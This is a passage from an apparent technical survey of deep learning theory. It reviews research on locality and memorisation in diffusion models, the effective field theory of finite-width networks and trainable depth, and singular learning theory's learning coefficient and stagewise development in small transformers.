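### Locality from the data

A U-Net can use information from the whole image, and transformers have no built-in locality, yet both generate new images. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, concluded that locality comes mainly from the training images. They measured how strongly each output pixel depends on each input pixel in a U-Net and a diffusion transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks' patterns were similar, and both resembled that of the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser.

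The Wiener filter multiplies each principal component of the noisy image by λ/(λ + σ²), where λ is the variance of the training images along that component. The learnability formula in the kernel section has the same form. Neighbouring pixels in varied photographs are strongly correlated, so the filter relies on nearby pixels, and it uses a smaller area around each pixel as the noise falls. In centred portraits, distant pixels such as those of the two eyes are also correlated, and networks trained on such portraits also relied on distant pixels.

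To check that the data were the cause, Lukoianov and colleagues added a W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 image and trained a new U-Net. A W appeared in the network's dependence pattern. They then calculated the shape of the patches from the Wiener filter, without measuring anything on the network, and compared several formulas with a trained U-Net without self-attention.

| Method (average r²) | CIFAR-10 | Centred faces | MNIST |
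|---|---|---|---|
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter alone | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Formula with patches from the Wiener filter | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second network, different random seed | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The score for Kamb and Ganguli's formula on CIFAR-10 U-Nets fell from 0.90 to 0.30. Part of the drop may come from the setup, since Lukoianov and colleagues trained a different U-Net, generated images in 10 steps and reported averages instead of medians. The copying formula's score also fell, from 0.41 to −0.55, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The ranking is harder to dismiss. A linear filter that cannot build patch mosaics matched the network better than the patch theory did on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 and MNIST no formula matched a network nearly as well as two networks matched each other.

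The architecture still matters. Kamb and Ganguli's residual network could use at most a 17×17 region for each pixel, and the version of the theory without position information described it best on CelebA. Their U-Net could use the whole image, and the version with position information described it better on the same dataset. Lukoianov and colleagues also give the architecture a role, though they call it secondary to the data.

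### Larger networks, early in training

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, extended the patch theory to U-Nets with self-attention and to diffusion transformers. The theory's predictions matched individual generated images best after 10 to 30 epochs (passes through the training data), with an r² of about 0.9, and the match slowly worsened with further training.

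They also derived how large a patch can be before the formula starts to copy training images. Picking out one image from 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits of information. If a noisy patch carries more information than that about the original image, the weights concentrate on a single training image and the formula copies it. With less information, the weights stay spread out and the formula generalises. The width of the largest patch that avoids copying is roughly proportional to σ√(ln n), where σ is the noise level and n is the number of training images. The limit therefore shrinks as the noise falls, and increasing the training set from 50,000 to 5 million images widens it by only about 20%.

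The best patch size for denoising is close to this limit, which explains why the measured patches shrank as the noise fell. Calculated sizes could eventually replace the measured ones, although Hunt and colleagues still calibrated the patch scale when they compared the formula with trained networks. They acknowledge that the theory leaves out other tendencies that training or architecture may produce, such as a bias towards linear denoisers.

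### When an image commits

Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) had earlier used statistical mechanics in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* to predict when a generated image takes on its main features, but not what the image would be. They measure time by how much noise the image contains. At time t, the original image has been multiplied by e⁻ᵗ and noise has been added to make up the difference. Generation removes the noise, so it runs from large t down to zero.

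Their first prediction concerns the moment when an image commits to a class, such as panda or seashore. They call this moment speciation, and it comes at

t_S = ½ ln Λ

where Λ is the variance of the training images along their strongest principal component. At larger t, the noise hides the difference between the classes.

To test this, they trained U-Nets on five image sets with two classes each. They stopped the generation of an image partway, made two copies, and finished each copy with different random noise. If the image's class was already settled, both copies should end up in the same class. The predicted times, calculated from the training images alone, ranged from 0.56 to 2.05. In all five sets, the share of matching pairs rose from about half to nearly all around the predicted time. The change is gradual, though, and they note that choosing a slightly different point within it would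 have been just as valid.

The second prediction concerns collapse, the moment when a perfectly trained model becomes bound to one training image. For n images made of d independent numbers with variance 1, it comes at

t_C = ½ ln(1 + 1/(n^(2/d) − 1))

For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 (50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each), t_C is about 2.5, when only 8% of the original signal is present. Delaying the collapse until t = 0.5 would require about 10³⁰⁶ images.

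Pixel values in real photographs are not independent, so Biroli and colleagues estimated the collapse time from the entropy of the noisy training images. The estimates agreed well with the times they measured in U-Nets. They had to train these networks on only 200 or 2,000 images, because with more data the networks did not get close enough to the optimum, which copies the training images. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same two transitions for diffusion models that use discrete symbols instead of continuous pixel values, and reports support from experiments on real data.

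### Memorisation comes later with more data

No dataset contains 10³⁰⁶ images, so something else must keep ordinary networks from reaching the optimum, where they would only copy their training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that training usually stops before networks get there. They trained U-Nets with 1 to 16 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if it was at least three times closer to its nearest training image than to the second nearest.

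With 4 million weights, the networks produced good faces after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. They began to memorise after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. At these rates, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start memorising before it produced good faces. Wider networks learned and memorised sooner. Memorisation still started later for larger datasets when every step used all the images, so the delay was not caused by individual images being repeated less often.

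This result also limits the patch theory. A U-Net that memorises after long training cannot have a fixed restriction to small patches.

Bonnaire and colleagues explained the two timescales with a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. As in the kernel limit, each component of the error shrinks at a rate set by an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues form two separate groups. The large ones, which do not depend on the number of images, control how soon the network learns the general distribution. The small ones control memorisation, which takes time proportional to the number of images. The derivation is a post hoc explanation, because the experiments came first, and it yields the linear growth but not the figure of 300 steps. The main experiments used gradient descent with momentum, whereas engineers mostly train diffusion models with Adam. In a test with Adam on artificial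 data, the same two timescales appeared after far fewer steps.

### What the predictions needed

All these predictions concern behaviour, and Kamb and Ganguli's concern individual outputs. The wide networks of Lee and colleagues, discussed in the kernel section, also had predictable outputs, but their features barely changed during training. The patch theory does not need to assume that features barely change, because it does not describe the weights. It assumes that training finds the best denoiser within certain limits and calculates that denoiser directly from the training images.

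Kamb and Ganguli published their formula together with its first tests, as most of the kernel papers did. The formula had been public for nine months when Lukoianov and colleagues ran their benchmark, and it did worse there than a generally successful theory should have. Biroli and colleagues fitted nothing to the networks, and their weaker claim, which concerns only timing, has held up better so far.

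The networks were small by current standards. The largest that Bonnaire and colleagues trained had 16 million weights, and the images in all these experiments were at most 64 pixels across. None of the experiments used text prompts, which most people use to direct image generators.

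## Effective field theory: finite width and the limits on depth

The kernel limit and the feature-learning limit both describe infinitely wide networks, but real layers have a few hundred or a few thousand units. Physicists usually handle this kind of gap by adding corrections to the idealized theory. For example, the ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules, which works well for a thin gas. For a denser gas, physicists add terms in powers of the density and stop once the remaining terms are too small to matter. The result is called an effective theory, a description that keeps only the quantities that matter at the scale of interest. The first neglected term roughly indicates its error.

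Roberts and Yaida (2021), in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, applied this approach to neural networks in a book based on research with Boris Hanin. Their small quantity is 1/n, where n is the width. The mathematics comes from field theory, the physics of quantities that have a value at every point in space. A network has an output for every possible input, so a network with random weights resembles a randomly fluctuating field. (An effective theory of grokking, which a later section covers, shares the name but not this expansion.)

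### The Gaussian starting point

Each unit in a wide layer sums many random contributions, so its value follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) over random draws of the weights. In the infinite-width limit, the units in a layer are also independent. The distribution of the untrained network's outputs then depends only on the correlation between the outputs for each pair of inputs, which can be calculated layer by layer.

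At finite width the units are not quite independent. All the units in a layer read the same signals from the layer before, and if those signals happen to be large, the sums all tend to be large together. Physicists call such dependence an interaction, and *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points* (2026) argues against treating it as a mere technical error around the infinite-width limit. Roberts and Yaida write the distribution of a trained network's outputs as a series:

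p(f) = p₀(f) + p₁(f)/n + p₂(f)/n² + …

The first term is the kernel limit, where features stay fixed. Feature learning first appears in the second term, which they calculated in full for fully connected networks.

### Signals that neither vanish nor explode

The infinite-width term alone has practical consequences. If the initial weights of a ReLU network have variance C/n, each layer multiplies the squared signal by C/2 on average, because ReLU units replace negative sums with zero and so remove half of it. Over 100 layers, the squared signal shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size if C = 1.8 and grows about 14,000 times if C = 2.2. Gradients shrink or grow at the same rate on the way back, so the early layers of the first network hardly learn and training the second diverges. The signal and gradients stay steady only when C = 2. Roberts and Yaida call this condition criticality, after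 the critical points at which physical systems change phase.

Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1, so signals cannot grow without limit, but it can be hard to keep inputs distinguishable. If two inputs differ slightly, each layer multiplies the squared difference between their signals by a factor χ, which depends on the nonlinear function and on the spread of the initial weights and biases (constants added to each unit's sum). When χ is below 1, the network is in an ordered phase, where the signals from all inputs converge in the deep layers and gradients vanish. When χ is above 1, it is in a chaotic phase, where nearly identical inputs produce unrelated signals and gradients explode.

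### Predicting the greatest trainable depth

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) used this to predict which networks can be trained. Deep in the network, the difference between the correlation of two inputs and its final value shrinks as e^(−l/ξ), where l is the number of layers and ξ is a depth scale. In the ordered phase, ξ = −1/ln χ, so ξ is about 19 layers at χ = 0.95, about 100 at χ = 0.99, and infinite at χ = 1. The calculation uses no training data. Schoenholz and colleagues proposed that training fails once the network is much deeper than ξ.

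They trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers, with a range of initial weight variances, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. After 200 steps on MNIST, networks trained successfully up to a depth of about 6ξ, where only about 1/400 of the original signal remains. They took the factor of six from these results and could not explain it. The same 6ξ curve also marked the maximum trainable depth on CIFAR-10, on MNIST after 14,000 steps, and with a different optimiser. The theory therefore predicted how the maximum depth varies with the initial weight variance, up to a constant factor that had to be fitted.

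The theory also predicted that even a tiny amount of dropout removes the critical point, because randomly switching off different units makes two copies of the same input drift apart. No choice of initial weights would then allow unlimited depth. When Schoenholz and colleagues switched off just 1% of units, they could train networks of only about 100 layers, and the calculated depth scale again matched the boundary.

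*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) criticizes this line of research for never defining "signal propagation", the idea it uses to explain why depth scales matter. The criticism is fair, since the link between correlated inputs and successful training is a hypothesis, not a theorem. But the depth scale ξ has an exact formula, which the experiments tested.

In *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018) extended the theory to convolutional networks and found the same two phases and the same depth scale. They trained networks of 10 to 600 layers on MNIST, and the limit of trainable depth was again 6ξ. The factor of six had been fitted in 2016 and was applied to this different architecture without refitting.

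They then identified two problems in much deeper networks. The first is that, even at criticality, ordinary random weights stretch some signals and shrink others, and the imbalance worsens with depth. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this, as they did in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. After 90,000 steps, a 4,000-layer network with ordinary weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST, while one with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000 steps. The second problem is specific to convolutional networks. Each filter mixes neighbouring positions, so any pattern that varies across the image fades over many layers. The remedy they derived is to put all of each filter's initial weight at its centre.

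With both changes, Xiao and colleagues trained networks of up to 10,000 layers, which reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10. The number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on depth. Without the second change, a 2,048-layer network reached only about 70% on CIFAR-10. These results are the programme's best candidate for a prediction made in advance. Engineers had trained thousand-layer networks only with residual connections and normalisation (rescaling each layer's signals to a standard size). The theory showed how to train without them, and the method worked at depths that nobody had reached with plain convolutional networks.

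However, Xiao and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving after tens or hundreds of layers. They concluded that residual connections and normalisation probably improve models as well as making them easier to train.

### Why the corrections grow with depth

Criticality keeps the signal steady on average over random draws of the weights, but an engineer trains one particular draw. In a critical ReLU network, each layer multiplies the squared signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/n. After L layers, the variance of the squared signal, relative to its squared mean, is

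(1 + 5/n)^L − 1 ≈ 5L/n

Each layer adds 5/n, so the total depends on the ratio of depth to width. The right-hand side is the leading correction in Roberts and Yaida's expansion. For other activation functions only the constant changes, to 2 for linear networks and 2/3 for tanh. The table compares three ReLU networks, each with about 10 million weights.

| Layers × width | Depth/width | Leading correction | Exact value |
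|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 40 × 500 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 × 100 | 10 | 50 | about 10²¹ |

The leading correction is almost exact for the first network, a fair approximation for the second, and useless for the third. In the third, a few random draws produce enormous signals and almost all the others produce practically none, so the average is typical of neither. Roberts and Yaida distinguish three regimes. Networks with a ratio near zero behave like kernels, and those with a small but nonzero ratio learn features in a way the theory can describe. When the ratio is well above 1, the theory breaks down, and they expect training to fail too.

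Hanin and Rolnick's *How to Start Training* (2018) had already tested this effect during training. When layers differ in width, the ratio becomes the sum of 1/width over the layers. This sum closely predicted how many passes through MNIST a network needed to reach 20% test accuracy. Networks that alternated layers of 30 and 10 units learned at about the same speed as networks of the same depth with 15 units in every layer, since 1/30 + 1/10 equals 2/15. Putting the wide layers first or last made no difference, as the theory predicted. Networks with 20 units per layer have a smaller sum and learned faster. The test is clean but covers only the start of training, since 20% accuracy on ten digits is only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing.

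Day, Kahn and Roberts (2023), in *Feature Learning and Generalization in Deep Networks with Orthogonal Weights*, calculated that the leading fluctuations do not grow with depth in tanh networks with orthogonal initial weights. They also found that deep networks of this kind performed better on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The limit on depth therefore comes partly from the usual way of drawing random weights.

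### The best ratio of depth to width

Roberts and Yaida also estimated the best ratio. They calculated how much information one half of the units in the output layer carries about the other half before training. This information increases with depth at first, as the units become correlated, and then the next correction pulls it down. It peaks at

r* = 4 / ((20 + 3k)ν)

where k is the number of outputs and ν is the constant 5, 2 or 2/3 from above. For ten classes and a width of 500, the formula recommends about 8 layers with ReLU and about 60 with tanh.

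The quantity it maximises involves no data and no loss. Roberts and Yaida chose it because related quantities serve as training objectives when data have no labels. This choice also makes the best depth depend heavily on the number of outputs. For a ReLU network that sorts images into 1,000 classes, the formula gives nearly 4,000 units of width for every layer of depth, which is hard to believe as practical advice.

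The formula has little experimental support. *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks* (2025) applied the theory to small networks that predict the binding energies of atomic nuclei. It varied the width from 4 to 1,000 units at a depth of four layers and concluded that a best ratio of depth to width exists. This supports the general idea but not the particular value of r*.

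*The Depth Delusion* (2026) predicts a critical depth for transformers. In models of width 512, the loss fell from 3.945 with 2 layers to 3.435 with 16, then rose to 3.468 with 24, close to the predicted turning point. But the rise is small, and a learning rate that suited the shallower models better could have caused it. The same analysis gives GPT-3 a critical depth of about 23 layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers and was the leading language model of its day, so exceeding the critical depth evidently does not ruin a model.

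### Transformers

Normalisation and residual connections, which all standard transformers have, solve much of the problem that criticality addresses. Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023) give this reason for leaving out the criticality analysis in a footnote to *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*. They also leave out the finite-width corrections, which they did not need and which would have made their calculation four times as long. They use the infinite-width term to work out how initial weights and learning rates should scale with width. µP also addresses this question, but their scalings mostly follow the kernel limit.

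They tested an image classifier with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each of four scaling schemes and repeated the best runs with three random seeds. The kernel scaling gave better accuracy and fewer sudden spikes during training than the standard single learning rate. Almost all the gain came from using a learning rate about 1,000 times higher for the positional embeddings, the numbers that encode where each patch lies in the image. A hybrid of the kernel and µP scalings did best, and µP did worst. Since they used a single width, the experiment does not test how well µP transfers settings between widths.

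The theory produced a useful recommendation for a realistic model. But the recommendation came from the part that treats the network as infinitely wide, so the experiment is not evidence for the finite-width corrections.

### If residual connections already solve the problem

Defenders of the programme can answer that a theory should explain why engineers' remedies work, and Roberts and Yaida try to do this for residual connections. In their version, each layer adds its output to γ times its input. At criticality, the constant ν for a ReLU network becomes

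ν = (1 − γ²)(5 − γ²)

With γ² = 0.9, ν falls from 5 to 0.41, and the best depth for ten classes at a width of 500 rises from 8 layers to almost 100. Residual connections had been standard for years, so this is a post hoc explanation. Less obviously, it also implies that the usual choice, γ = 1, breaks criticality unless the network has normalisation or something similar, and that residual connections should harm networks shallower than r*. This second claim would be easy to test on small networks, but the book reports no such test.

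*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* reports no experiments. Roberts and Yaida write that they checked every formula but left out the plots, because readers would learn little from seeing matching curves and could easily repeat the checks. Readers can verify the algebra themselves, but a public record of the checks would also show how far the approximation holds on networks that weren't chosen to suit it, and when the predictions were made.

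### Field theory since 2025

Ringel, Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of Statistical Field Theory in Deep Learning*, review the wider field and warn against expecting one simple linear equation to describe every trained transformer, because a transformer would then be equivalent to a linear model, and linear models have never performed nearly as well. The researchers propose predicting averages instead, as physicists do for large random logic puzzles. The ratio of variables to constraints determines whether a typical puzzle is easy, although it does not give the solution to any particular puzzle.

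They give three reasons for optimism: the infinite-width limit, which is the theory without its corrections; the transfer of settings from small models to large ones, which grew out of µP; and scaling laws, which began as an empirical finding that field theorists can now partly derive. They also caution that a theory's equations can be harder to solve than the network is to train. The width expansion has this problem. For 1,000 inputs, the infinite-width description requires about a million numbers and the first correction about a trillion, because it involves every group of four inputs. The next correction would involve groups of six.

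Some recent work called neural network field theory studies physics rather than how networks learn from data. *Optimal Architecture and Fundamental Bounds in Neural Network Field Theory* (2026) uses networks with random weights to simulate physical fields and looks for the design with the smallest finite-width errors. *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer* (2026) examines how well finite networks can represent quantum theories.

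### Predictions about trained networks

The programme has no public record of predicting how a trained network behaves. Its confirmed predictions are about which initial weights allow a network of a given depth to train and how quickly networks of different shapes start to learn. The trainable-depth formula is derived from the network at initialisation, so it cannot distinguish a network that learned digits from one that learned faces.

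Roberts and Yaida's first-order solution could in principle go further, because it gives the distribution of a trained network's outputs on new inputs, including the effects of feature learning and the training algorithm. Testing it would mean repeating, at a more moderate width, the 2019 experiment in which Lee and colleagues trained 100 very wide networks. A successful test would support the theory only for the collection of networks as a whole. Roberts and Yaida warn that when depth is large relative to width, networks vary so much between random initializations that the theory no longer reliably describes any single one.

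## Singular learning theory: the shape of the loss and the stages of training

Most of effective field theory's confirmed predictions concern networks that have barely begun to train. Singular learning theory starts instead from a solution that training has already found, and measures how much room there is around it for other weight settings that work about as well. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it from about 2000 as a theory of Bayesian statistics. The research organisation Timaeus and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who now works there, have since led its application to neural networks and, with their colleagues, have run most of the experiments.

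### Many weights, one function

A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b returns the input unchanged whenever ab = 1, for example when a = b = 1 or when a = 2 and b = ½. If the right answer is always the input itself, all these pairs are perfect solutions, and they form a curve along which the loss is zero. Larger networks have far more ways to change their weights without changing their output. For instance, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values.

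Classical statistics assumes that a model is regular, meaning that different settings always give different predictions and the loss rises in every direction from the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. Statisticians can then compare models by applying a fixed penalty for each adjustable quantity. The penalty is one point in Akaike's score, from the first section, and half the logarithm of the number of examples in a Bayesian counterpart called BIC. As Kurumadani (2026) points out in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, neither rule applies directly to neural networks. These are singular models, with flat directions in the loss, so a penalty for every weight would count many that make no difference.

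Watanabe replaced the count of weights with a measurement of volume. Consider all the settings whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and some models also have a logarithmic factor. For a bowl-shaped loss with d weights, λ is d/2, and flat directions lower it. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares two losses with two weights each. For w₁² + w₂², λ is 1, so making the tolerance 16 times smaller leaves a sixteenth of the area within it. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is ¼, and the same change leaves half the area.

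Halving an already small tolerance takes λ more bits of information about the weights, which is why Lau and colleagues treat λ as a measure of complexity. They defined the local learning coefficient (LLC) as the same exponent, calculated only from the weight settings near one solution. Two solutions can therefore differ in complexity even when they come from the same network and have the same number of weights.

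### The free-energy formula

Bayesian learning does not settle on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a starting probability, called the prior, and then multiplies this by the probability that the setting assigned to the training data. The result, once rescaled to add up to 1, is called the posterior. With n examples, a setting whose loss is higher by ε loses a factor of e^(nε), so around any solution only the settings within about 1/n of the minimum still matter. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ. Taking minus the logarithm of the total probability around the solution gives Watanabe's free-energy formula:

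score = n × loss + λ × ln n

The region with the lowest score has most of the posterior probability, and a region that scores s points lower than another is e^s times as probable. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the full theorem, which has further terms that grow more slowly than ln n.

Suppose a network has a simple solution with an LLC of 5 and a complex one with an LLC of 50, and the complex solution's loss is 0.01 lower. The table leaves out the loss that both solutions share.

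| Training examples | Simple solution (0.01n + 5 ln n) | Complex solution (50 ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45 | 345 |
| 10,000 | 146 | 461 |
| 48,500 | 539 | 539 |
| 100,000 | 1,058 | 576 |

The simple solution has the lower score until about 48,500 examples, and the switch is abrupt. At 45,000 examples the simple solution is about 10¹⁴ times as probable as the complex one, and by 52,000 the complex one is more probable by almost as large a factor. If the two losses were equal, the simple solution would remain more probable with any amount of data.

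As data accumulate, the posterior should therefore jump repeatedly and suddenly from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. The deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues also improve in steps, but they do so because gradient descent learns strong patterns faster than weak ones. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the comparison between solutions to grokking, which a later section covers.

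The coefficient also determines how well Bayesian learning does on new data. If the model can represent the true rule exactly, and the learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by posterior probability, the expected loss after n training examples exceeds the minimum by about λ/n. With λ = 5 and 10,000 examples, the excess is about 0.0005.

### Measuring the LLC of a trained network

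Mathematicians have worked out exact learning coefficients for only a few kinds of model, because each needs its own difficult calculation. For other networks, Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. Their sampler starts at the trained weights and takes thousands of small steps. Each step combines a gradient step on a random batch of examples, a pull back towards the starting point, and some random noise. The estimate is

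LLC ≈ (n / ln n) × (average loss along the way − loss at the trained weights)

The sampler's noise level depends on n and is set so that each bowl-shaped direction raises the average loss by about ln n/(2n), which adds ½ to the estimate. A direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing. For 50,000 examples, the multiplier n/ln n is about 4,600, so an average rise in loss of 0.01 gives an LLC estimate of about 46.

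Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients Miki Aoyagi had recently derived. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They then trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even though most runs reached a training loss of zero. They observed this correlation rather than deriving it, and it does not show that the lower LLC caused the better accuracy.

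The estimator's accuracy on deep linear networks may not carry over to other networks. According to *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026), the sampler is not guaranteed to converge, and it is hard to tell whether it has without a known answer to compare against. The formula also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Researchers mostly use the estimator to rank networks or parts of networks, and rely less on the estimated values themselves.

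### A switch from pentagon to hexagon

The clearest success of the free-energy formula is in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies a tiny network trained to compress six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two and then reconstruct the original six. The network represents each input as an arrow in a plane. In one solution, the six arrows form a regular hexagon. In another, five form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input.

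The network has 18 parameters, so a regular model of this size would have an LLC of 18/2 = 9. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so one direction is free and the LLC is 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the three parameters that belong to the ignored input are also free, so the LLC is 14/2 = 7. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.048 against 0.069. The formula therefore implies the posterior should favour the pentagon when data are scarce and the hexagon when they are plentiful. Chen and colleagues calculated that the switch should come at about 600 examples.

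Chen and colleagues tested this by sampling from the posterior with ten random datasets of each size. The hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples. The formula is exact only for unlimited data, so it might not have worked with a few hundred examples. Below about 400, they found the samples harder to classify and advised against reading much into the comparison.

Chen and colleagues derived the losses and coefficients rather than fitting them to the samples, although they published the calculation and the test in the same paper. But the prediction was about the Bayesian posterior, which the sampler approximates with a great deal of computation, and not about a network trained in the usual way. When they trained the same model by gradient descent, they never saw a pentagon turn into a hexagon.

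Training did show other jumps. They started one set of runs near a square arrangement, which has a high loss, to make jumps more likely. They started another set from random samples of the posterior for 100 examples. In both sets, the loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values they had calculated for their list of solutions, and the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped. They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that every such jump in training has a counterpart in the posterior. Their analysis supported it for most of the jumps and was inconclusive for two.

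### Stages in small language models

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, applied the idea to a language model with about 3 million weights. The model has two layers, each with eight attention heads that work in parallel, each attending to particular earlier tokens. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout training, treated each plateau in its curve as a boundary between two stages, and then looked for matching changes in the model.

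| Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads in the first layer began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads in the second layer completed an induction circuit |
| After 17,000 | No significant change that they could find |

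An induction circuit continues a repeated sequence by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. (The next section explains how researchers identify circuits.) Four of the five stages matched something recognisable, even though the LLC calculation uses no information about word pairs or induction. Similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues retrained the model from other random seeds.

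But the theory did not predict what each stage would contain. Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, and a search through enough measurements will turn up some matches by chance. The theory also did not predict that the LLC would fall between steps 6,500 and 8,500. In the typical switch, like the one in the table of scores above, a more complex solution replaces a simpler one. A second transformer, trained on artificial regression problems, also had two stages in which the LLC fell, while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the score, so the falls do not contradict the formula, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem.

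*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) measured the LLC of one attention head at a time by letting the sampler move only that head's weights. Heads that did the same job had LLC curves of similar shape over training. In the second layer, heads that had memorised many common phrases ended training with higher LLCs than heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets.

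They also measured the coefficients on computer code instead of ordinary text. Because code often repeats names and syntax, they expected the induction heads' coefficients to rise and those of the phrase-memorising heads to fall, and both happened. The coefficient of one of the two induction heads rose much more than the other's, so they predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. When they switched off each head in turn, the examples on which the model's predictions worsened most without this head did involve more punctuation and special characters. These predictions concern the internal structure of one model, are based on measurements of that same model, and give the direction of an effect but not its size.

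### Changing the data to change the algorithm

The same sampler can also show which training examples affect which parts of a network. As it moves the weights of one attention head, the loss on the whole dataset and the loss on any given token both vary. How much they vary together gives the head's susceptibility to that token, which estimates how much more or less tightly the data would constrain the head if the token counted slightly more in the training data. Calculating it doesn't require retraining the model.

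Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights. Tokens with similar susceptibilities fell into 510 clusters with recognisable themes, such as words that start sentences or the exponent 2 in mathematical expressions. About half of the clusters matched features that an established interpretability method had found in a larger Pythia model.

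Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reversed the calculation. They chose the change in structure they wanted and worked out the smallest reweighting of the training data that should produce it. In their first experiment, they identified the tokens most strongly tied to the induction circuit in the 3-million-weight model, then retrained the model with those tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, training four models at each setting. When the tokens were removed from the loss, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When the tokens counted more than usual, the heads formed sooner and became stronger, and at four times the usual weight many models had three induction heads instead of one or two.

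The result matched the prediction, but anyone who knew what an induction circuit does could have guessed that a model would not learn to copy repeated sequences if they were ignored in training. The susceptibilities did identify the relevant tokens without researchers specifying what to look for, which would matter more for a structure that nobody understands yet.

In a second, harder test, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is properly nested. They left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "))((". A network can then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets, and only its answers on the omitted strings show which rule it learned. Since both rules have zero loss, the free-energy formula implies that the posterior should favour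 the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet tried to raise the LLC of one rule by adding examples on which both rules give the same answer.

They used susceptibilities to find examples that would put the nesting rule at a disadvantage. The examples were strings that would be properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. They predicted that adding more of these strings would make networks more likely to learn to count. Someone without the theory might well have guessed the opposite, because adding near misses is a common way to teach a classifier a rule. Networks trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 31% on the omitted strings, which a counting network gets wrong and a nesting network gets right. With the added examples, the average fell to 0.4%, and all 100 retrained networks had learned to count.

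Examples chosen to raise the LLC of the counting rule increased the average to about 50%, which was also the predicted direction. But Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients and found that these examples had lowered the LLC of both rules, and that of the nesting rule by much more, so only the first set of examples worked through the intended mechanism.

The bracket experiment is one of the strongest results in this field, judged by what was predicted. The prediction was derived from a calculation and concerned behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. However, it was not quantitative, and the networks were small transformers trained on a task designed to have exactly two solutions.

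### A test on a billion-weight model

In all these experiments the researchers built or trained their own small models, or had no independent account of the structure that the measurements were supposed to detect. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used Pythia-1B, which its developers released with 154 checkpoints saved during training. The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 blocks of ordinary units. They first identified the circuit of 26 components that the model uses to choose a closing bracket, by removing components and watching the predictions change. The model picks the right bracket only about 60% of the time.

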